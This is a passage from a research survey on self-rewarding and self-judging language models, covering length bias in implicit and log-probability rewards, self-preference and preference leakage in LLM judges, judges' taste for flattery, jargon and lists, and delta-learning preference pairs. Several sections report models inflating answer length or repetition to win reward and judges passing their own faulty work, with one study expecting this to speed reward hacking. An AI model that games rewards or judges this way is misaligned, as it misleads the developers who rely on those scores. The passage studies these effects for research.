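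Chen and colleagues suspect that the preference for length comes from the original labels, because annotators tend to favour longer answers. But they show that chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback have nearly balanced lengths, so the labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Taking the best and worst of 16 answers magnifies any bias in the score, though it can't create one.

The arithmetic of the score suggests another cause. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. When the trained model itself wrote the text, the average log-ratio of the next token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Every further token therefore adds something to the score on average. Imagine a vocabulary of two words, to which the trained model always gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference model 0.5 each. The average log-ratio per token is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or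 0.02. Answers of 100 tokens then average 2 before multiplication by β, and answers of 300 tokens average 6, although nothing in the example rewards length. (This is exact only for plain sampling. Chen and colleagues used settings for Zephyr that favour likely words.)

### A penalty that centres the length gap

To correct the score, DICE subtracts a fixed amount for every character:

$$\text{corrected score}=s(y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

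Here s(y) is the implicit reward and |y| is the length of the answer in characters. A search tries different values of α, rebuilds the pairs with each, and keeps the value that brings the length gap closest to zero. This takes little compute because the answers and their probabilities already exist, so a new α only reorders the answers. For the first round, the best value was 0.023, which changed the length gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

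At that setting, 1,031 extra characters lower the reward by 0.023 × 1,031, or about 23.7 units. For example, a hypothetical 2,600-character answer with an implicit reward of 60 loses 59.8 units and ends at 0.2, while a 2,000-character answer with a reward of 50 loses 46 and ends at 4. The short answer now scores higher, because the long one needed a lead of more than 13.8 units to stay ahead. The size of a unit depends on β and on how far training has moved the model, so 0.023 has no meaning for another model.

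| Zephyr after one round | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pairs, no penalty | 2,570 | 15.37% | 13.32% |
| Own pairs, α = 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.31% | 18.88% |
| Half UltraFeedback pairs, no penalty | 2,600 | 19.08% | 15.92% |
| Half UltraFeedback pairs, α = 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.67% | 19.03% |

Zephyr's length-controlled win rate was 12.69% before this training. Training on pairs scored without the penalty raised it by less than a point, while training with the penalty raised it by about six. The raw win rate also rose in the first two rows, so GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's judge, preferred the shorter answers even without an adjustment for length. Doubling α cut the answers to 876 characters and lost most of the gain. Chen and colleagues also tried putting a length penalty in the DPO loss instead of in the scores. The better setting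 of that method reached 16.3% and left the answers at 2,629 characters.

The lower half of the table shows the effect of replaying old pairs, the other part of DICE. A model that learns only from its own scores may keep reinforcing its mistakes, so Chen and colleagues mix in pairs from the first round of DPO. They call these human preference data, although the labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, as Shen, Wang and colleagues note in *AIPO* (2024). Replay helped less than the penalty did. Zephyr's best length-controlled win rate was 18.9% with no old pairs, 20.7% when they made up half the data, and 13.4% when they made up all of it. Llama did best when old pairs made up a tenth of the data, but its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than with none.

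After two rounds, Zephyr had gained 8.02 points on AlpacaEval and Llama had gained 9.35, reaching 27.55%. Both lost most of these gains in a third round. Chen and colleagues chose β and the share of old pairs by their results on AlpacaEval, which inflates the AlpacaEval figures. But the gains also held on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts with a different judge, where Llama rose from 22.3% to 39.1%. Llama's raw win rate on AlpacaEval began 2.7 points below its length-controlled win rate and ended 3.4 points above it. According to AlpacaEval's regression, length therefore came to help the model more, even though the search had brought the average length gap close to zero. This is possible because length may still predict the label for some kinds of prompts.

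Chen and colleagues also ran the loop on the same two models with Yuan and colleagues' rubric. The best length penalty they found was zero, so the models needed no length correction with the rubric, although they had produced a large length gap when they scored answers by probability. But the length-controlled gains with the rubric were smaller, at 1.5 points for Zephyr and 3.6 for Llama after two rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

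### Plain log-probability favours short answers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* leaves out the reference model, so the score is log π(y | x), again a sum over tokens. No token has a probability above 1, so no term is positive and nearly every additional token lowers the score. In the two-word example, the average is about −0.67 per token, which gives −67 for 100 tokens and −202 for 300. In the same example, dividing by the reference probability gave a small average gain per token.

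Shen and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave its own answers an average log-probability of about −0.27 per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer scores −27 and a 400-token answer scores −108. To match the shorter answer's score, the longer one would need an average of about −0.07 per token, or a typical token probability of 93% instead of 76%. In their data, longer answers tended to have lower log-probabilities, with a correlation of −0.69.

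*Why Self-Rewarding Works* assumes that all answers have the same length, so its guarantees don't cover a loop that compares a 50-word answer with a 500-word one. A developer who ranks answers by raw probability in such a loop should expect the shorter ones to win most of the time.

The guarantees also concern the model's confidence rather than the quality of its answers. The main quantity is the condition number κ, the average over prompts of 1/π(y* | x), where y* is the answer that the model itself finds most likely. If that answer has a probability of 0.01, κ is 100. If it has a probability of 0.5, κ is 2. An update counts as a failure on a prompt when the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. In the hardest cases, the failure rate after one update is at least of the order

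$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where κ₀ belongs to the starting model, n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. Over repeated rounds the influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially, which is how the paper explains why the loop can recover from a poor start.

Success in this sense makes responses less diverse. With log π as the reward, the ideal update raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results. If β is 1, three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round and to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. The entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 1.23 and then to 0.66. With β at 0.1, a single ideal round would give the first answer 99.6%. Actual training moves a model much less. This concentration may be what a developer wants for a mathematics problem with one right result, and the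 paper cites work in which log-probability outperformed trained reward models on reasoning. But on the question about sleep, the model would give nearly everyone the same advice in the same words.

### Two scores from one model

A self-rewarding model trained with DPO can score its answers with a rubric or with its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, checked how often the two agree. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with a rubric and compared the two verdicts after each round. The verdicts differed on 48% to 50% of the pairs the model had just trained on and on 50% to 52% of the new pairs.

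The implicit reward and the rubric disagreed on about half of all pairs, probably because the rubric scores carried almost no information. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known labels, this model's rubric verdicts were right only about half the time, and any scorer disagrees with random verdicts on about half of all pairs. Three rounds of ordinary self-training with the implicit reward raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.7% to 14.2%, while the same training with the rubric left it unchanged.

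Zhou and colleagues then trained the two scores to agree. For each pair of answers, the model produces two probabilities that the first answer is better, one from the implicit rewards and one from the judge's verdict, averaged over two prompts and both orders of the answers. When one score gives either answer a probability of at least 70%, an extra loss pulls the other score towards it. DPO uses only the pairs on which both scores agree. On RewardBench, verdicts on which the scores agreed were more accurate than those from either score alone, which is good evidence that agreement filters out some errors. It can't filter out errors that both scores share, and a preference for long answers may well be one.

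### Answers also grow when an outside model scores them

If self-scoring were the main reason answers get longer, a loop with an outside scorer should keep them short. Zhou and colleagues ran such a loop alongside their others, with Skywork-Reward-8B, a separately trained reward model, as the scorer. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned Mistral-7B and used 4,000 prompts per round from the same source.

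| Scorer | Length before (characters) | Length after three rounds | Length-controlled win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with a rubric | 965 | 1,192 | 10.7% |
| The model, by implicit reward | 952 | 1,390 | 14.2% |
| Outside reward model | 945 | 1,291 | 15.9% |
| The model, where both its scores agree | 953 | 1,941 | 24.9% |

Answers grew by 37% with the outside scorer, compared with 24% with the rubric and 46% with the implicit reward. They grew most with the agreement method, doubling in length. Two scorers biased toward long answers are most likely to agree when one answer is much longer than the other, so the filter may have concentrated their shared bias. But this run also had the largest gain after adjustment for length, so some of the extra text probably improved the answers. The results also depended on the starting model. With the same rubric, Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers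 grew from 1,549 characters to 2,871, while its length-controlled win rate hardly changed (23.5% to 24.0%).

Answers can grow far more than this when an outside model scores them. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, on preference judgments from Starling-RM-34B, a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. The first round used existing answers from other models. In the next two, OpenChat wrote two answers to each prompt and Starling picked the better one. Without a length penalty, the average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues describe these answers as full of meaningless repetition. The raw win rate was 57.6%, and the length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. On Arena-Hard, the model did worse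 than it had after a single round of DPO.

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, with α set to 0.02. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, this term is +2, so the pair starts with a loss of 0.13 instead of 0.69, and its initial weight in training falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. They applied the term from the second round on. The final model's answers averaged 2,045 characters, and its length-controlled win rate was 50.5%. Between the last two rounds of sampling, the average score from the Starling reward model rose from −5.28 to −4.31 while the answers grew no longer, so longer text was not the only way to raise the score.

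*AIPO* comes closer to separating the effect of the model that writes the answers from the effect of the model that scores them. Shen and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's labels, then on UltraFeedback with labels from PairRM, a small outside ranking model, and finally on Mistral's own answers, also ranked by PairRM.

| Who wrote the answers | Who ranked them | Average length after training (characters) |
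|---|---|---|
| Various models | GPT-4 | 1,664 |
| Various models | PairRM | 1,623 |
| The model in training | PairRM | 2,198 |

Output length differed by 575 characters when the writer changed and by 41 when the scorer changed. On-policy answers can therefore lengthen the output even if the model never scores them. Shen and colleagues found that spreading the same number of pairs over more rounds improved benchmark results but amplified what they call length exploitation. The effect was generally smaller in stronger starting models.

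They suspect that the DPO loss is partly responsible. Two answers from the same model are very similar (0.86, compared with 0.64 for the pairs in UltraFeedback), and the model assigns them almost equal probability. A ranker therefore has little basis for choosing between them, but the loss still pushes their probabilities apart. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis directly. Another possibility is that when two answers are otherwise alike, length is one of the few differences left for the ranker to reward.

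Their modified loss gives more weight to a pair when the reference model already assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. Since plain log-probability tends to be higher for short answers, the loss also gives more weight to pairs with a short chosen answer, which counteracts the growth in length. With this loss and an additional term that keeps the chosen answers likely, Mistral's answers averaged 2,423 characters, compared with 2,736 for an earlier model that others had trained from the same start with ordinary DPO. Both used the same ranker, but the earlier model answered UltraFeedback's own prompts, while Shen and colleagues had their model write new ones in each round. The loss may therefore not explain the whole difference.

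An outside scorer doesn't reliably produce a better model than self-judging does. When Wu and colleagues replaced Llama-3-8B's own judgements with those of Starling-RM-34B, the length-controlled win rate after one round was 24.63%, compared with 27.85% for the self-judging version. The same reward model took OpenChat from 17.7% to 50.5%.

Newer models' answers also grow longer under reinforcement learning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) reports on Qwen3 models trained with a range of judges, including Gemma, Gemini and GPT-oss models. The judges checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted total became the reward. On PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, answers grew from about 1,900 tokens for law and 2,400 for finance to about 4,900, just below the cap of 5,000. Answers lengthened with every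 judge. By the end of training, the cap cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. A longer answer can meet more criteria, so some of the added text may be useful, but Plesner and colleagues did not test how much.

They also had Qwen3 8B judge its own answers to medical questions from another benchmark, HealthBench. Its score on the hard questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and its answers grew only slightly or slowly in length. The drop seems to come from Qwen3 8B being a poor judge of any model, not just of itself, because two smaller Qwen3 models also fell below their starting scores with it as the judge.

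None of these comparisons isolates the effect of self-scoring. The loops differ in starting model, prompts, loss and the number of answers per prompt, which ranges from two for OpenChat to 16 in DICE. Zhou and colleagues held most of this constant, but they report one run per scorer, and their scorers differ in accuracy as well as in whether they are internal. After the first round, each model writes new answers, so the scorers no longer rate the same answers. Plesner and colleagues trained without an effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could have allowed the drift under any judge. The outside scorers aren't fully independent of the internal ones. GPT-4's preferences shaped both Starling-RM-34B and the implicit rewards in DICE, and a version of GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval results for both. A fairer test would give one fixed set of answers to several scorers of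 equal accuracy, compare the length gaps, and then train identical models on the resulting pairs.

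## Do models favour answers written in their own style?

A model that scores its own answers highly may be biased towards its own writing, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the raw preference rates are misleading about which model is biased. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama was evenly split between the two. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Compared with the panel, Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers, and Llama, which had looked neutral, overvalued its own by 4.5 percentage points.

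### Subtracting a gold judgement

Their measure, the DBG score, subtracts the panel's verdict (the "gold judgement") from the judge's. Let δ be the difference in true quality between the judge's own answer and the other model's, and let b be the undeserved bonus that the judge gives its own answer. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge prefers it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference over all prompts x:

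$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\bigr]$$

If the two answers are equally good and the bonus b is 0.5, the judge prefers its own 62% of the time instead of 50%, a score of 12 points. If its own answer is better by 2 units, the same bonus raises the rate only from 88% to 92%. A low score can therefore result from a small bias or a large gap in quality.

The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The main judges tested were Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) and Gemma 2 (9B), each with pretraining only and with post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and limiting answers to 200 words reduced the effect of length. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74% of comparisons on a sample of AlpacaEval prompts. That is probably good enough for averages, but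 the subtraction hides any preference that the panel shares with the judge, such as a liking for lists.

The most convincing results come from models of similar quality. The panel gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 48.6% of the wins against Gemma-2-9b-it. Judging the same answers, Llama gave itself 61.0% and Gemma gave itself 66.0%. Their DBG scores, which measure how far each model's win rate for itself exceeds the panel's, were 12.4 and 14.6. Self-preference isn't universal, though. The pretrained Qwen2.5-72B gave itself only 5.7% of the wins against its post-trained version, while the panel gave it 18.5%.

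Chen and colleagues also found that larger models generally had lower scores. When Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B judged their own and each other's answers, the larger model scored 0.4 and the smaller one 21.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are fairer because they judge better. But the smaller model may have had no preference for itself. It gave its own answers 49.5% of the wins, about what a coin toss would give, while the panel gave them 27.9%. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will appear to favour itself when its own answers are worse.

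### Rewriting both models' answers in one style

To test whether style causes self-preference, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this experiment, so the scores before rewriting differ slightly from those above. In the table, each judge compares its own answers with those of the other model in its family, which is either larger or smaller.

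| Judge | Style of both answers | Wins it gave itself | Wins the panel gave it | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original | 72.5% | 69.2% | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 58.8% | 57.4% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 49.5% | 30.8% | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 49.8% | 42.6% | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Original | 69.7% | 67.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 57.6% | 56.4% | 1.2 |
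| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Original | 40.7% | 32.3% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 49.5% | 43.6% | 5.9 |

All four scores fell, and Chen and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that content may account for what remained. The two columns of wins support a weaker conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B gave itself almost exactly the same share of wins before and after the rewriting, and its score fell because the panel gave its rewritten answers more wins. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave itself more wins after the rewriting, but the share the panel gave it rose more. In the attractive style, however, the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose from 2.0 to 5.8.

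After rewriting, the panel therefore judged the two models' answers to be closer in quality, which leaves less room for any judge to err. Comparing embeddings suggested that the content had hardly changed. If so, the panel had itself been rewarding the larger models' style.

### Better answers, recognised answers and probable answers

Researchers have offered several explanations for self-preference. The judge's own answers may really be better, the judge may recognise its own text, it may favour text to which it assigns high probability, or the same training data may have shaped both its writing and its judging.

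In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the first explanation with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. Their ratio is the judge's error rate on its own answers divided by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 3% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 2.

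On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, most of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares two small error rates. The mistakes of a model that programs well may be harder for any judge to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all the judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but fell to zero in the easiest.

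Better answers can't be the whole explanation for this, because every answer in the calculation had failed. But it doesn't prove a preference, because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing code will probably misunderstand it again while checking the code. Grouping by the average judge can't correct for a misunderstanding specific to one model. On simple instructions like "no commas", which leave little to misunderstand, the ratios were much closer to 1, and only two were clearly above it. A repeated misunderstanding still has the same practical effect as a preference, since the judge passes its own faulty work.

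Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They reported that self-preference correlates with a judge's ability to identify its own text. Two years later, Pombal and colleagues found the same correlation. They also found more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked one answer against a list of criteria, perhaps because a direct comparison makes a judge's own text easier to identify. But the correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, because a distinctive style would make a model's own text both easier for it to identify and more likely to be preferred.

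Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, explained self-preference by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so an average of −0.27 gives a perplexity of 1.31 and an average of −1 gives 2.72. Unlike raw log-probability, it doesn't penalise long answers just for having more tokens. Nearly all the judges in their experiment favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and a model's own answers tended to have lower perplexity for it than other models' answers. On this account, a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, because it prefers the most predictable text. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was linked less strongly to perplexity than to recognition or answer length, so perplexity is unlikely to be the full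 explanation.

### Judges favour models trained on their answers

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on the judge's own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models compare the fine-tuned copies' answers.

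The leakage score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two, which is 50%. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage and the corresponding one for Gemini and its student. Both judges compare the same answers, so differences in quality can't produce the score.

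The score, averaged over two benchmarks, was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Student models built on Qwen-2.5-14B gave a similar pattern. The score cancels any preference that two judges share, so GPT-4o and Llama may both favour the same kind of writing and still score near zero.

The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro, which are other models from the same series as the teachers. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro, it was 2.8%. A new student trained only on an earlier student's answers still produced scores of 19% to 22%. The score rose with the teacher's share of the training data, so mixing in answers from other sources reduces it.

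This experiment is evidence that judges can favour their own students' answers without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify these answers, the judges did about as well as chance. But BERT, a much smaller language model trained for the task, could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students' writing therefore carries clear marks of its source, and judges can respond to these marks without being able to identify the source.

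Style seems to be an important part of these marks. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the original style was removed, to 9.8% without the formatting and to 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing either style or formatting lowered the score of 18.8% by about four points, and removing the wording lowered it by less than one. This is better evidence about style than the DeepSeek-V3 rewriting, because a change in the quality of the answers would affect both judges. It also fits poorly with a pure perplexity explanation, which predicts that changing the wording should matter a great deal.

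Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data by fine-tuning the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same public set of conversations, UltraChat. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 when judging each other's answers and their own. The versions that Meta and Alibaba had post-trained with their own data and methods scored 6.1 and 7.6. Much of a model's apparent preference for its own text may therefore be a preference for the style it learned in post-training. That would explain why judges favour their students, and why the preference weakens as the judge becomes more distantly related to the teacher.

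### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

If a judge's preferences come from training, they should also affect how it rates answers it had no part in writing. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five such preferences in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by turning "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Because both versions had been rewritten, the judges could not simply be reacting to signs of editing.

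For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet). On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs.

The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. This was the strongest of these preferences but one of the least harmful, since people liked the lists about as much and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. The models preferred the longer version only 60.1% of the time, but people shared that preference less. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The three judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the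 time, while people chose them about half the time.

Two scorers can choose answers with a given feature equally often and still disagree on individual pairs. If people and a reward model each choose the flattering answer in half of 100 pairs, they may choose it in the same 50 pairs or in opposite ones. A reward model that matches people's overall rate can therefore still favour the wrong answer in a large share of pairs during training.

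The reward models' training data may explain part of the problem. All four were trained on Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, barely above the 50% that would indicate no association. The reward models relied on these features much more heavily. Across the five features, presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices on the counterfactual pairs, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

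Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another of the features. Disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but only by about 3 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already chosen lists as often as people did and now chose them less often. The experiment shows that training pairs can change a reward model's preferences. It is weaker evidence that the original imbalance created those preferences, since the imbalance for jargon seems too slight to explain such a strong preference on its own.

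### A taste for bullets depends on the length of the text

A judge's preference for formatting may not be fixed. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, a single-author preprint from July, Ballı (2026) showed three judges the same correct answer in plain text and with a bullet in front of it, and asked which version was more faithful to the source. The bullet should not affect that judgement. The table gives the share of cases in which the judges chose the bulleted version.

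| Judge | One or two words, English | One or two words, Turkish | 16 words or more, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |

DeepSeek preferred plain text for short answers and bullets for long ones, so averaging over answers of mixed lengths could make it look neutral. GLM's preference for bullets weakened as answers got longer, and Gemini almost never chose bullets.

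The short and long answers were different texts, however, so something other than length may have changed. A programming error cut off the short Turkish answers after a few words. The plain version also always came first, so Gemini's results might show only that it picks the first option when the two say the same thing. Ballı's results are a good reason to report formatting preferences separately for short and long answers, but they don't establish how length changes those preferences.

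### When one model wrote both answers

In a self-judging loop, the judge usually compares its own answers only with one another, so a constant preference for its own text has no effect. If two answers have qualities of 3.0 and 2.8 and the judge adds a bonus of 0.5 to each, the difference is still 0.2. If the pool also contained other models' answers, the same bonus would lead the judge to choose its own answer over an equally good one from another model 62% of the time.

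When a model judges pairs of its own answers, self-preference can distort the result only if the bonus varies between answers. Suppose the better answer merits 3.0 and the other 2.8. The judge adds 0.2 to the better answer, which is unusual for the model, and 0.6 to the other, which has the model's typical opening and layout. The totals are 3.2 and 3.4, so the weaker answer is chosen. A preference for probable text would have this effect and would favour the model's most typical answers. A DBG score can't detect the effect, because it measures only how a judge treats its own answers relative to another model's.

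The counterfactual pairs are closer to a self-judging loop, because GPT-4o wrote both versions of each answer and was also one of the judges. Differences in authorship therefore can't explain its choices. A preference for length, flattery or vagueness can still affect how a judge chooses between two answers from the same model, although ordinary samples from one model probably differ less in these features than deliberately exaggerated versions do.

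If a judge overlooks an error in one of its own answers, as in the false passes that Pombal and colleagues counted, it may give full marks to both the faulty answer and a sound one. Length or formatting may then determine which one becomes the chosen answer. Pombal and colleagues did not train models on these verdicts, but they expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking.

In one version of their experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini pick the better of two answers to each prompt instead of writing the training answers, then trained the students on the resulting pairs with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students were trained on the teachers' own answers. A model thus seems to pass on much less of its particular style by choosing between answers than by writing them. The pairs could still be biased, because if GPT-4o and Gemini both prefer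 long answers, that preference would reach both students without raising the score.

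## Pairs written by two fixed models, and pairs drawn from many

Some preference datasets use no judge. One model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, so the label depends only on which model wrote the answer.

### The larger model's answer always wins

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model through preference training, even if neither answer is good. The chosen answer may be no better than what the model already writes, so that imitating it would do nothing or make the model worse. But if the rejected answer is worse still, training on the pair can lead the model to write better answers than the chosen one.

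Geng and colleagues make such pairs without a judge by using model size as a stand-in for quality. The larger of two models from the same family writes the chosen answer, and the smaller one writes the rejected answer. The smaller model will sometimes write the better answer, but the labels only have to be right on average.

In the main test, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers to about 265,000 prompts and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. These pairs were used to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. DPO on the pairs raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which came from much larger models and cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements, raised the average to 63.0.

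The Allen Institute for AI then used the size rule in its Olmo 3 family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the reasoning model to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning made it worse, but training it to prefer Qwen3-32B's answers to those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B made it better. For the Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, the developers combined pairs from these two models with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

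The same mechanism works on style. In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues defined the better answer as the one with more section headings in bold. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such headings per answer before training. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both answers left it at 6.1. A consistent difference of one heading pushed the model far beyond anything in its training data. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the pairs will have many unintended differences like this.

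### How well one feature identifies the chosen answer

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure such differences by feature accuracy, the share of pairs in which a feature such as bold type correctly predicts the chosen answer. The prediction is the answer that has the feature, or a coin toss if both answers have it or neither does.

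Let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature, and b the share in which only the rejected answer has it. The guess is right in the first case, wrong in the second, and right half the time in all other pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} = a+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

Now let c be the share of pairs in which both answers have the feature. The feature then appears in a share p_c = a + c of the chosen answers and p_r = b + c of the rejected ones. Subtracting one from the other removes c, so a − b equals p_c − p_r:

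$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(p_c-p_r)$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones contain bold type, bold type alone identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. When rejected answers have the feature more often, this accuracy falls below 50%, but reversing the guess brings it above 50%. Curci and colleagues therefore use the absolute value of the difference between the two percentages.

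They derive the formula by assuming that the two models write independently of each other, but the derivation above doesn't use that assumption. In both datasets in the table, 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers have bold type. In the first dataset, the two answers are independent. In the second, the rejected answer has bold type only when the chosen one does too, which might happen if the same prompts lead both models to use it.

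| | Only chosen has it | Only rejected has it | Both | Neither | Feature accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 56% | 6% | 24% | 14% | 75% |
| Overlapping answers | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 75% |

The formula therefore also covers self-judged pairs, in which one model writes both answers and the difference between chosen and rejected answers comes from selection. It also applies when a model makes the pair by revising its own answer. Suppose a model puts a list in half of its answers and writes two answers to each prompt. In half of the pairs, exactly one answer has a list. If the judge picks that answer 70% of the time, a is 35% and b is 15%. Lists then appear in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, and the feature accuracy is 60%.

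When a pair is only two samples from one model, the answers will match on whether they use a list in at least half of the pairs, so even a judge that always picked the list could not raise the feature accuracy above 75%. This limit does not apply to pairs from two different writers. If one always uses lists and the other never does, the accuracy is 100% before any judging. A self-judging loop can also exceed 75% if the judge picks the best and worst answers from a larger pool.

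### Why more data do not remove the bias

Unlike random labelling errors, a difference between two writers' habits doesn't cancel over many pairs. In the example with 80% and 30%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would usually give a feature accuracy within about two points of 75%, and a sample of 100,000 within about 0.2 points. With more data, the estimate gets closer to 75%, not to 50%.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the generator-level delta, which is the difference in capability between the two models that write the answers, from the sample-level delta, which is the difference in quality within one pair. The same two models can write one pair with a large difference in quality and another with hardly any. Their formatting may be much more consistent across pairs, which would make it easier to learn than quality.

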